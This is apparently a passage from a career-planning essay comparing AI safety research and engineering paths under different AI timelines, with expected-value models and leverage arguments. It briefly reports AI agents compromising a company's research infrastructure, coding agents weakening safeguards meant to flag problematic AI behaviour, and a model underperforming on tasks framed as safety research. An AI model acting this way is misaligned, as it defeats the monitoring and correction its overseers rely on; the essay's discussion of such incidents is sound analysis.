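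Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. This shows that the models' judgement of this kind improved in less than half a year, but not that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

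AI models look weaker in Epoch AI's tests on its own work, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch grades them by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average in October. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, and none met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model with these failures of research taste would be a poor safety researcher, however well it codes.

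OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised their agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop" in interviews, according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

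It is fairly clear that AI took over routine monitoring, troubleshooting and ordinary code first, then well-specified experiments. It still does badly at more demanding systems code, and at deciding which questions are worth asking and which results to believe. How long that will last is much less clear, and a student who chooses research because AI lacks this judgment may find that AI has acquired it before they graduate.

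### Why judgement should gain value first

The case for research follows from the model. As AI writes more code and runs more experiments, the work it can't do becomes scarce and limits everything else. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

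On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Checking the results took a lot of work, even though mathematics is one of the easiest fields in which to do it. If a safety team's agents produce 50 plausible findings a week, the team will need people who can identify the five that matter.

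If this argument is right, people who can choose and judge experiments should become more valuable until AI can do that too. This is consistent with the view of the employers who expect Connectors to matter more as AI takes over daily experimental work.

But both careers involve a mix of the model's two inputs. Most engineers spend much of their time on things other than code, and many researchers spend most of theirs running experiments that someone else designed. In the second row of the table, AI writes most of the code unaided. If we assume for simplicity that everyone is equally good at non-coding work, a junior engineer who codes 95% of the time would be worth about half as much as before, and a junior researcher who spends 80% of the time coding other people's experiments would be worth 15% less. A senior engineer who codes 40% of the time would be worth 1.8 times as much, and a research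 lead who codes 10% of the time would be worth 2.6 times as much. I made up these shares of time, but for almost any realistic shares, the gap between junior and senior is larger than the gap between engineer and researcher.

### The case for engineers

Senior engineers may also be the best people to direct agents, because they understand the code better and can quickly see when an agent has gone wrong. Suppose a task takes a person six hours and an agent succeeds at it alone 35% of the time. An inexperienced engineer needs an hour to check the result and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. That takes 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours on average, which saves 1.1 hours. A senior engineer who can check the result in ten minutes needs about 4.1 hours and saves 1.9, nearly twice as much.

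This advantage depends on agents failing fairly often. At a 79% success rate, the inexperienced engineer saves 3.7 hours and the senior one 4.6, only about a quarter more. The argument is therefore stronger for difficult systems work than for routine tasks. There is also little direct evidence that experience makes people better at directing agents. Someone who has used agents since their first year of university may be better at it than someone who learned to program without them.

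The other argument for engineers is that somebody must build and run safeguards when they matter most. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a training service, which it later restored with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while staff hardened the systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. Until 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning compute for its Astra-class models went to testing the new protections.

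In those two weeks, OpenAI needed people who understood its training systems and could change them quickly. A new theory of alignment would have helped little. If the most dangerous period of AI development consists of several such emergencies, engineers already in place could matter more than anyone else.

AI agents could write much of this code, perhaps faster than human engineers, but a company has good reason to supervise them. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent capable of building a monitoring system may still be the wrong choice to build it, particularly if the system is meant to monitor similar agents. Human engineers are valuable here because they are trustworthy, a factor the model does not include.

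OpenAI's response suggests that such events increase the demand for safety staff. Its measure of effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other teams and the aftermath of the July incident. Since some of the extra people already worked there, an outside engineer who had spent years preparing for such an event might have added less than they had hoped.

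I think the argument about safeguards is the better of the two, but it supports only some engineering careers. It applies to people who understand large production systems and work where those systems are. It offers little support for a new graduate who writes experiment code that an agent could write next year.

### Whether AI will automate safety research later

People who expect AI to take over safety research later than other AI research usually argue that safety has no simple score. The best evidence on this question so far comes from a safety problem with a simple score.

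In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in scalable oversight, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, and closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

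People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The poor transfer is more worrying for safety, because the agents did extremely well on a measure that didn't fully capture what the company wanted to know. Someone had to find that out and decide what to measure instead.

AI will probably take over some kinds of safety research sooner than others. It may take over problems that have a trustworthy score as early as it takes over the rest of AI research. People should be needed for longer on problems where the main difficulty is knowing whether the score means anything. Testing for deception is one of these, because a model that deceives its testers well will get a good score.

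AI research in general could plausibly become harder to automate, which would narrow the difference. Once models can do week-long tasks, a developer needs about a week to test whether a change has made them better at those tasks. Researchers have quick measures for some improvements, such as how well a model predicts text during pretraining or how much it costs to run, but not for many others. Safety researchers could never run the most natural long test, which would be to give a model enough power to take over and see whether it does. They already rely on short proxy experiments, and an agent can run hundreds of those in a day.

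AI can speed up safety experiments, but it doesn't help much in working out whether a short test predicts what a powerful model would do, which seems to be the harder part. OpenAI also found that one of its models did worse on tasks framed as safety research than on comparable tasks framed as capabilities work. If that happens more widely, the need for people who can recognise poor work will last longer on safety teams than on other teams.

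AI could therefore plausibly take over safety research later than other research, but a student can't count on the delay lasting many years. The delay favours people who study whether tests and methods can be trusted over people who improve scores on established tests. A student can choose between these two kinds of work without changing careers.

### If AI overtakes researchers as well

So far, AI in the model helps only with code. If it later supplies 7 units of the other work unaided too, C and N are both 8, output is 8, and an hour of either kind of human work is worth exactly what it was before AI arrived. The researcher's 2.83-fold premium disappears because judgement is no longer scarce.

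Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that a team can always use another person's ideas. Experiments need chips, which are limited. Suppose a team can run only 100 experiments a month. If the average human proposal is worth 6 units and the average AI proposal 4, the team gains 2 units each time it runs a human proposal instead of an AI one. Once the average AI proposal is worth 10, the team loses 4 units each time. It would then do better to use the chips for the AI's proposals, even though the researcher is as good as before.

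The greatest danger for someone who trains slowly is that the period when researchers are most valuable may end before they finish. In one hypothetical timeline, AI takes over most coding at the start of 2029 and overtakes human researchers at the start of 2031. A researcher who is already trained in 2029 gets two years at 2.83 times the old value, equivalent to 5.7 ordinary years of work. A student who finishes a PhD in 2032 contributes only what they produced as a student. An engineer who starts in 2028 and can only code gets one ordinary year and then two at 0.35 times the old value, for a total of 1.7 ordinary years. If they can move into designing and judging experiments in 2029, and are half as good at it as the trained researcher, the total is 3.8.

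The order changes if AI doesn't overtake researchers until the start of 2040. The PhD graduate then has eight years at 2.83, or 22.6 ordinary years, while the engineer who moved into research has 16.6 if they never get better at it. They probably would get better, since they would have been doing research for three years by the time the graduate arrived. With enough practice, they could overtake the graduate's total as well.

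In these examples, the PhD is worthwhile if the period between AI taking over the code and AI taking over the research judgement is long or starts late. Under the most aggressive forecasts, that period lasts only about a year, so nearly all of the extra value would go to people who already have research judgement when it begins.

Some safety researchers may remain useful even after AI becomes better at research than they are. If a company's AI writes its safety research and nobody is sure the AI has the right aims, someone has to decide whether to believe the research. A person can be useful for this even if they are a much worse researcher than the AI, just as an auditor can catch fraud at a company they couldn't run. They would need to know in depth how safety arguments fail, and engineers would need to keep records that the AI couldn't alter. But the company might not need many such people,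 and if it had to choose them quickly, it would probably pick staff it already knew.

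## Whether work counts for more if human-level AI comes soon

A year of safety work may do more good if human-level AI arrives in 2030 than if it arrives in 2045. How much a given effort would achieve if AI arrived at a particular time is called its leverage. Leverage is separate from how likely that arrival time is, so an unlikely scenario with high leverage can still deserve most of a person's effort.

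Suppose human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. A year spent preparing for early arrival does 10 units of good if AI arrives by then, and a year spent preparing for late arrival does 2 units if it doesn't. Neither does any good in the other case. Preparing for early arrival is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average, and preparing for late arrival is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, even though AI is four times as likely to arrive late.

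Most real work helps somewhat in both cases, which narrows the gap. But if leverage varies even roughly this much, someone choosing between a quick path and a slow one can't plan only for the most likely date.

### Ord's case for training first

In July 2014, nearly 12 years before his essay on broad timelines, Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, about when people should do each kind of work against threats such as human extinction. He described five effects that bear on the answer.

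Only *nearsightedness* favours waiting. People see distant problems less clearly, so they often work on the wrong thing. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learns that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She would have achieved more by starting later.

The other four favour starting early. *Course setting* means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability, such as those from a degree, which are useful for longer if they come early in a career. *Growth* brings in people or money that then bring in more. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. *Serial depth* matters when steps must happen in order, as when builders finish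 one storey before starting the next. He was least certain about this effect, because the business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most.

The table applies his effects to three kinds of technical work.

| Effect | PhD | Basic research | Engineering on current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Weak for general skills, strong for a narrow thesis | Strong, because it targets systems nobody has seen | Weak if dangerous systems resemble today's |
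| Course setting | Little, until the student can judge a whole field | Can show that a popular approach won't work | Can show within months that a method fails in practice |
| Self-improvement | The main benefit | Builds research judgement | Builds skill with large systems, some of which AI may soon match |
| Growth | Produces future supervisors | A new direction can attract more researchers | Shared tools let other people do more |
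| Serial depth | Delays whatever work needs the degree | Strong, because later results build on earlier ones | Weak, because most tasks take weeks or months |

Ord assumed that roughly human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, citing a survey of 174 experts whose median date was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Over such a span, he thought early research on a specific risk could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more specialist research in the decades after that. The first decade ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule the time for technical work has begun.

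If human-level AI comes soon, the case for spending years on training is much weaker. Ignoring the work students do before they graduate, someone with 30 years until human-level AI who spends five on a PhD has 25 left, so the degree must make them 1.2 times as productive to make up for the lost time. With ten years, it must make them twice as productive, and with seven, 3.5 times. The case for recruiting others weakens even more. If recruits bring in others at the rate technical safety staff have been growing, 21% a year, their number rises about 300-fold in 30 years but only 2.6-fold in five.

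Nearsightedness matters less too, which helps technical work. In 2014, six years before GPT-3, a researcher had to guess what kind of system would become dangerous. If automated AI R&D arrives by 2030, it will probably come from successors to the models that engineers test today. Ord's advice to set a course early still holds, because finding out this year that a test for deception doesn't work saves more effort than finding out next year. His warning against early research on specific risks mostly doesn't apply over such a short span, though it still applies to basic research that assumes a very different kind of AI.

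Even in 2014, Ord accepted some early technical work, because it could show whether a risk was credible or give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers. Later events fit this fairly well. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, Todd said that people who took its advice to work on AI in about 2015 or 2016 now often hold senior posts in safety teams, non-profits and governments. Their early work seems to have been useful at least partly because it put them in a position to do more later. But Todd was recalling the people who succeeded, and he didn't say how many others had left the field.

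### Why an unlikely early date could still deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive strengthens the case for early technical work. If it comes soon, only people already working on the problem will be able to prepare for it, whereas many others will have a chance to help if it comes late.

He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Since nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work people will have done by the deadline. This gives

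value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (*p*₁/*p*₂) × (*n*₁/*n*₂) × (*r*₂/*r*₁),

where 1 stands for early AI and 2 for late AI, *p* is the probability of each, and *n* is how relevant work done now would turn out to be.

Cotton-Barratt asked a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early AI was worth about three times as much as work on later AI, although the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

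His other model gave the opposite answer. It assumes that work attracts more work, so that someone who adds 1% to everything done so far leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. The value of new work then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, not how much they will have done by the deadline. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. Which model fits better depends on whether a person mainly solves problems or mainly draws others in.

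The estimates were also very uncertain. Combining the most extreme answers in the first formula gives anything from about 0.1 to 150. The ratio of probabilities has changed since then, as Cotton-Barratt's early period runs to 2035, which is close to many current medians. If early and late AI were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the models would give 15 and 3, so both would favour work on early AI. But other things have changed, and someone deciding in 2026 would want to compare the late 2020s with the 2030s.

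### Fewer people and more familiar systems

People who recommend acting as if time is short usually assume that if human-level AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety, it will be easier to foresee who will build the AI and how, and the risk will be higher. They also assume that anyone who turns out to be wrong can switch to long-run plans later.

The effect of having fewer people could be large. If the field had about 725 technical staff in autumn 2026 and keeps growing by 21% a year, its staff will do roughly 1,800 person-years of work by autumn 2028 and 22,000 by autumn 2036. If the field always grew at that rate, work done before autumn 2026 adds about 3,800 person-years to each total. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption about doublings, an extra year of work would add about 4.6 times as much if human-level AI came in 2028 as if it came in 2036.

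Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people who take an early date seriously have unusual influence because most people don't take it seriously. That argument has weakened somewhat since public attention surged in September 2026. A more basic problem for newcomers is that the field would be small in 2028 partly because few people would have had time to become useful, and a student who starts training now could easily not be useful by then either.

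Predictability helps people who already know what they want to work on. *Timelines to what?*, an essay on career decisions and AI, points out that if AI comes soon, we probably know which companies and countries will build it, which general techniques they will use and which politicians will be in charge. A safety engineer can then test a safeguard on a system similar to the one it has to protect, while someone preparing for AI in 2045 may be preparing for a design that nobody has thought of yet.

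But if AI comes in 2045, the people working on it in 2044 will see it as clearly as today's engineers would see a system that arrives next year. Predictability is therefore a reason to put off specific work on distant systems, but it doesn't show that the distant case matters less. It is also a weak reason to avoid general training. *Timelines to what?* distinguishes general training from specific work when it discusses a two-year master's degree. The graduate arrives late if AI comes soon, but can use the degree in whatever situation they find. Research aimed at a distant date has a further disadvantage, because researchers must guess what AI development will look like by then.

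A PhD student who learns to design good experiments on language models can probably apply that skill to the systems that replace them. The risk is much greater for a student whose thesis assumes one particular architecture, because the work may not apply to later systems.

### High risk and hopeless cases

The danger is probably greater if human-level AI comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, says that AI would then be likely to improve faster once it could do its own research. Many proposed safeguards use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, which works less well if the stronger models pull ahead quickly. But today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than some future kind of AI.

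Extra work on AI safety doesn't necessarily do more good when the danger is greater. A common model treats the chance of success as an S-shaped (logistic) function of total effort. Extra effort then adds little to that chance when success is very unlikely or very likely, and much more in between. On such a curve, a little extra effort raises the chance of success in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current chance.

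For an optimist, *p* might be 50% if AI comes soon and 90% if it comes late. Extra effort then has 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8 times, as much effect in the early case as in the late one. For a pessimist, *p* might be 5% if AI comes soon and 50% if it comes late. Extra effort then has only 0.0475/0.25, or about a fifth, as much effect in the early case. Although both think early AI is more dangerous, the optimist should conclude that work counts for more if AI comes soon, and the pessimist that it counts for less.

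Delaney gives arguments for focusing on either early or late arrival of human-level AI. If disaster is unlikely overall, much of the remaining danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, so people should concentrate on that case. If disaster is very likely, the scenarios in which humanity survives are probably those in which AI takes a long time to arrive, and work may do more good there. He calls focusing on these scenarios "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for betting on the few cards that could still win the hand.

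In 2021, a reader suggested to Lieberum that if human-level AI arriving within 15 years was nearly certain to go wrong, his career might matter mainly in scenarios where it took longer, even if those were less likely. Lieberum agreed that this was worth considering, but he didn't think the situation was hopeless with 15 or 20 years left.

The pessimistic view is hard to apply in practice because it depends on correctly judging which work is hopeless. If human-level AI comes in 2029, theoretical work that needs 20 years is hopeless, but a monitoring system that catches a misbehaving agent isn't. Even a pessimist could sensibly apply the argument only to some kinds of work.

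### Whether long-run work can wait

The remaining premise is that preparing for an early date has more option value. Someone who prepares for human-level AI in 2029 can still do a PhD or start a slow research project if it doesn't arrive that year, but someone who prepares for 2040 has no second chance if it arrives in 2029. Delaney thinks this asymmetry favours preparing for early dates, but he notes that some long-run work takes many steps in sequence and can't be hurried at the end.

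Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why adding more people, or even more AI researchers, may not speed up R&D. He imagines a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. More computing power lets a team run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips.

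Suppose a programme of basic safety research has six steps that must be done one after another, each taking two years even if the staff is doubled. If it starts at the beginning of 2027, it finishes at the beginning of 2039. If it starts five years later, it finishes five years later. Now suppose that from the beginning of 2032 AI can do each step in three months. The late programme then finishes in mid-2033. The early one has completed two and a half steps by 2032 and does the rest in ten and a half months, so it finishes less than eight months before the late one, despite starting five years earlier.

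The case for starting basic research now therefore depends on whether AI will shorten the steps or only let more people work at once. Trammell expects automated research to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, because AI copies can share code and results without years of training. He also notes that AI could become better at choosing research directions, which might remove some steps. But he is writing about research in general. In safety research, a step may consist of people understanding an idea well enough to see that it is wrong, and nobody has shown how far AI can speed that up.

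The learning in a five-year PhD also has to happen in sequence, so it can't be squeezed into the last year before human-level AI arrives. That is a reason to start a PhD now only if the training is necessary, and for Iterators it often isn't.

### Why juniors and seniors should aim at different years

Young people have the most to gain from extra years. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd guessed that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government could help perhaps 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. If so, young people might do better to bet on human-level AI arriving somewhat later, even though they could be too late. The difference is probably smaller in technical work, where a good graduate can contribute to experiments within months, but a researcher who can supervise ten people is still worth far more than a beginner.

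Todd pictured two curves, one for a person's ability, which rises over time, and one for leverage, which falls as more people join the field. He said the best year to aim at is where the curves cross. More precisely, it is the year in which ability multiplied by leverage is highest, which comes when ability no longer grows faster, in percentage terms, than leverage falls. These invented figures show how much that year can vary between people:

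| AI arrives in | Leverage | Graduate's ability | Graduate's impact | Senior researcher's ability | Senior researcher's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 2030 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 7 | 49 |
| 2033 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 2036 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 8 | 16 |

The graduate's impact is greatest if human-level AI arrives in 2033, and the senior researcher's is greatest if it arrives in 2027. Both would still have to weigh each year by its probability, but they could make different plans even if they agreed on every probability. Delaney similarly thinks that staff at frontier companies should focus on very early dates and high-school students on later ones.

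For the safety community as a whole, Delaney tentatively suggests planning around the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Ord's 2026 figures for transformative AI, that is roughly 2033. A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 would have just finished by then or be about to finish. Delaney calls his rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh every date, so it would be a mistake to reject a PhD because of this rule alone. Still, even a modest tilt towards early dates leaves little time for five years of training.

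### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought considered three dates for fully automated AI R&D. If it comes by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it, in a world much like the present one. If it comes in 2035, governments and businesses will have had years to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to be in the lead.

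The good done by preventing an AI takeover depends on how much a person can reduce the risk and on how good the future would be if no takeover happened. Arguments about leverage usually leave out how good the future would be. To estimate it, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities for every date:

- that no tiny group gains control of nearly all the world's resources;
- that no other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, does lasting damage;
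- that enough people with good values have power;
- that these people reason well and reach fair bargains with others, instead of locking in a mistake.

They then multiplied the four together. For 2027, Taylor's figures were 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21.

| Automated AI R&D arrives by the end of | Value of the future without a takeover (Taylor) | Value of the future without a takeover (MacAskill) |
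|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill disagree widely about how good the future is likely to be, but both place the highest value on the scenario in which AI R&D is automated in 2035. Its value is about 30% higher than that of the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures and about 50% higher on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on the earlier date.

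MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can work immediately would pass this test. Funders probably wouldn't, since it is hard to spend billions of dollars well at short notice. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing a coup, they lean towards even later dates.

The threshold is much less certain than it looks. Taylor described several of her numbers as "illegible guesses", and the two of them wrote that they might easily have ranked 2027 first on another day. They attribute 2027's lower value mainly to a greater risk that a few people seize power. But in their figures, that risk accounts for a difference of only 5% or 8% between 2027 and 2035. Most of the rest comes from their guesses about people's values and reasoning, and those guesses partly reflect the same worry.

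The comparison is still useful to a newcomer because it assumes people who can start at once. In December 2026, the end of 2027 is less than 13 months away. If automated AI R&D comes by then, an experienced software engineer who needs 4 to 12 months to become useful would get about nine months of work done at best, and a new doctoral student would get almost nothing done. Neither has much leverage in that scenario, however neglected it is. If automated AI R&D comes at the end of 2030, an engineer who becomes useful by the end of 2027 has three years to work. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 and works at half a researcher's rate after the first year would do a little over one year's worth of a researcher's work in that time.

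### Two people who start on the same day

Most of these arguments are about when someone starts, though they are easily mistaken for arguments for engineering. They apply to both an engineer and a research fellow who begin useful work on current models in January 2028. The work of both is more valuable if few people are working on the problem, or if the risk is higher but the situation isn't hopeless. Both work on familiar systems, and both can change their plans in 2031 if AI is taking longer than expected.

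The same arguments count against slow routes into engineering, such as a new graduate's path to a production safeguards post.

Lieberum came close to this point in his 2021 reply to the reader. He couldn't tell which role would be more useful if AI came soon, apart from the engineer's earlier start, but he expected a researcher to be worth more if it took somewhat longer. He wrote that research would seem the safer choice if the two roles were equally useful should AI come soon. This reasoning is sound for someone who can begin research immediately. But for someone who needs a five-year PhD first, leverage affects the decision mainly through the engineer's earlier start, which Lieberum set aside.

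Serial depth favours a particular kind of research, but only for people who begin it soon. A doctoral student gains the head start by working on the foundations of alignment from the first year, but loses it by spending five years on an unrelated thesis first.

Leverage affects the choice between research and engineering mainly because the time left determines which work is still possible. Forethought expects detailed plans for using techniques that are already available to be most valuable if AI comes soon. Somebody has to build those techniques into real systems, and that work suits engineers. With ten or fifteen years left, there would be time to discover better techniques, which gives more scope to people who can find new research directions. But even a company with one year left would need someone with enough research skill to tell whether its available techniques worked.

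## Calculating which path has the higher expected value

Lieberum would have fewer years of useful work as a researcher than as an engineer, so his choice depends on whether each year of research would do enough more good to make up for the difference. Suppose he could do useful work as an engineer after one year and as a researcher after five. These are round numbers that slightly favor the PhD, since most computer science doctorates take longer than five years. He needs to know the break-even ratio, which is how many times as much good a year of his research must do as a year of his engineering for the two careers to come out equal.

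### If the arrival date were certain

Assume that human-level AI arrives in exactly *T* years and that neither career does any good after that. The engineer works for *T* − 1 years and the researcher for *T* − 5, so

break-even ratio = (*T* − 1)/(*T* − 5).

If AI arrives in 15 years, the engineer has 14 years of work and the researcher has ten, so a year of research must be worth 1.4 times as much as a year of engineering for the two paths to have equal value. If it arrives in seven years, they have six and two years, and a year of research must be worth three times as much. If it arrives in five, the researcher finishes training just as the work stops mattering, so engineering has the higher value however much a year of research would be worth.

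The ratio climbs steeply as the arrival date gets close to the end of the PhD, from 5 for an arrival in six years to 9 for an arrival in five and a half. If someone plans around a single date, moving it by a few months can completely change the answer, and no forecaster can be that precise.

### If AI has the same chance of arriving every year

A simple way to include uncertainty is to assume that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*), so it halves every *m* years. A median of five years means a chance of arrival of about 13% each year.

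The amount of work someone can expect to do is the chance that they get to start, multiplied by the average time left once they have started. Because the yearly chance never changes, the average time left is the same whenever they start. It is *m*/ln 2, or about 1.44*m*. So the expected years of work are

- engineer: 2^(−1/*m*) × 1.44*m*
- researcher: 2^(−5/*m*) × 1.44*m*

Dividing the engineer's figure by the researcher's gives

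break-even ratio = 2^(4/*m*).

If the median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI is five years away, the engineer can expect 6.3 years of useful work and the researcher 3.6, a ratio of 1.74. The ratio falls to 1.20 with a median of 15 years and rises to 2.52 with a median of three.

The 4 in the formula is the engineer's head start in years, so people with a different head start can substitute their own number. A new graduate who needs three years to get a first research engineering job has a two-year head start over a researcher who needs five years. With a five-year median, the ratio is 1.32. An experienced programmer who can be useful in six months has a head start of five and a half years over a PhD student who needs six years, which raises the ratio to 2.14.

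So far the student does nothing useful before graduating, which is too harsh. Suppose instead that from the end of the first year the student does 30% as much as they will as a full researcher. The ratio becomes

1/(0.3 + 0.7 × 2^(−4/*m*)),

which is 1.42 for a five-year median, down from 1.74.

| Years until AI arrives (exact or median) | Exact date | Constant yearly chance | Constant chance, student does 30% |
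|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| 5 | No ratio is enough | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 3 | No ratio is enough | 2.52 | 1.73 |
| 1 | Neither does any work | 16.00 | 2.91 |

Student output matters most when time is short. In the last column the ratio cannot exceed 3.33, because a student does 30% of a researcher's work from the first year, even if they never graduate. This assumes the thesis is about safety.

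The formula also gives very different ratios for different current forecasts. Ord gave Wiblin a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which means a ratio of about 1.27. In January 2026, Kidd gave mid-2033 as his central estimate for human-level AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, which means a ratio of about 1.53 for someone choosing now. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 implies a median of about one year and a ratio of 16. Few people could expect to beat that ratio.

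### Why the two models disagree

A PhD can't be the better choice if human-level AI arrives in exactly five years. But if five years is only the median, a PhD breaks even when a researcher does 1.74 times as much good per year as an engineer, because AI might take much longer. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival with that median, there is a one in four chance that AI takes more than ten years, and those cases account for about 85% of the researcher's expected work.

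That makes the result depend on the part of the forecast that people know least about. The ratio rises from 1.74 to 2.48 if only work in the next ten years counts, perhaps because the important decisions will have been made by then or the field will look completely different. Retirement matters much less. Ending both careers after 40 years raises the ratio only from 1.20 to 1.25, even with a 15-year median.

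A small chance that human-level AI arrives late can also outweigh a confident forecast that it arrives early. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the median is one year, roughly the November forecast, and otherwise expects a median of 15 years. The ratio falls from 16 to 1.36, because nearly all of the years in which either person could work come from the unlikely late case, which therefore largely determines the average.

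This looks like a strong argument for the PhD, but it gives a year of work the same value in the early and late cases. If a year in the early case did ten times as much good, the ratio would be 2.6.

Forecasters rarely give AI a constant yearly chance of arriving. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord noted that forecasts by three experts with very different medians all had the same shape, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail. Halstead's August forecast for the Automated Coder is another example. Lifland and colleagues reported it as 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which works out at about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year after that. The Automated Coder is the wrong milestone for a researcher, but the shape of the forecast is useful. For someone who starts either path in January 2027, the ratio is about 1.8 if the yearly chance stays at 13% after 2035, compared with 2.9 if it is 24%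 throughout.

The constant-chance formula probably overstates the case for engineering when it extends a high chance for the next few years indefinitely. The exact-date formula overstates it much more and is useful mainly for understanding why people panic about starting a PhD.

### What both models leave out

Lieberum could also use the shortcut Ord applied to his book and ask only how likely he is to finish in time. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used a forecast from the prediction website Metaculus with a median of July 2027. It gave a 41% chance that general AI would come after January 2029, six years after he wrote, and a 9% chance that AI had already met the forecast's conditions. If we leave out that 9%, a career that began six years later would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay would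 be worthwhile if it made the person a bit more than twice as effective.

This shortcut agrees with the formula when the yearly chance is constant, but it is too pessimistic when there is a long tail, because people who finish in time can then expect a longer career. On Halstead's figures, the shortcut gives about 2.3 instead of the formula's 1.8.

Lawsen didn't trust the Metaculus figures and thought the true uncertainty was wider. He also objected to counting a PhD as an *n*-year delay. He argued that a PhD student is closer to a junior researcher, and that a PhD takes up the least productive years of a career, when an engineer would also be learning the basics. If the engineer is only half as productive as usual for the first four years, the ratio for a five-year median falls from 1.74 to 1.37.

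A reader replied that the calculation understated the urgency, because it valued a year of work equally whenever it happened. The safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, the reader thought, and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived, so moving a year of community building one year earlier would make it 10–20% more valuable. The formula can include this. If doing the same work a year earlier makes it worth a fraction *g* more, the ratio becomes

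2^(4/*m*) × (1 + *g*)^4.

With a five-year median, a *g* of 10% raises the ratio from 1.74 to 2.55, and a *g* of 20% raises it to 3.61. Over four years, a *g* of 20% affects the ratio more than the chance of AI arriving does.

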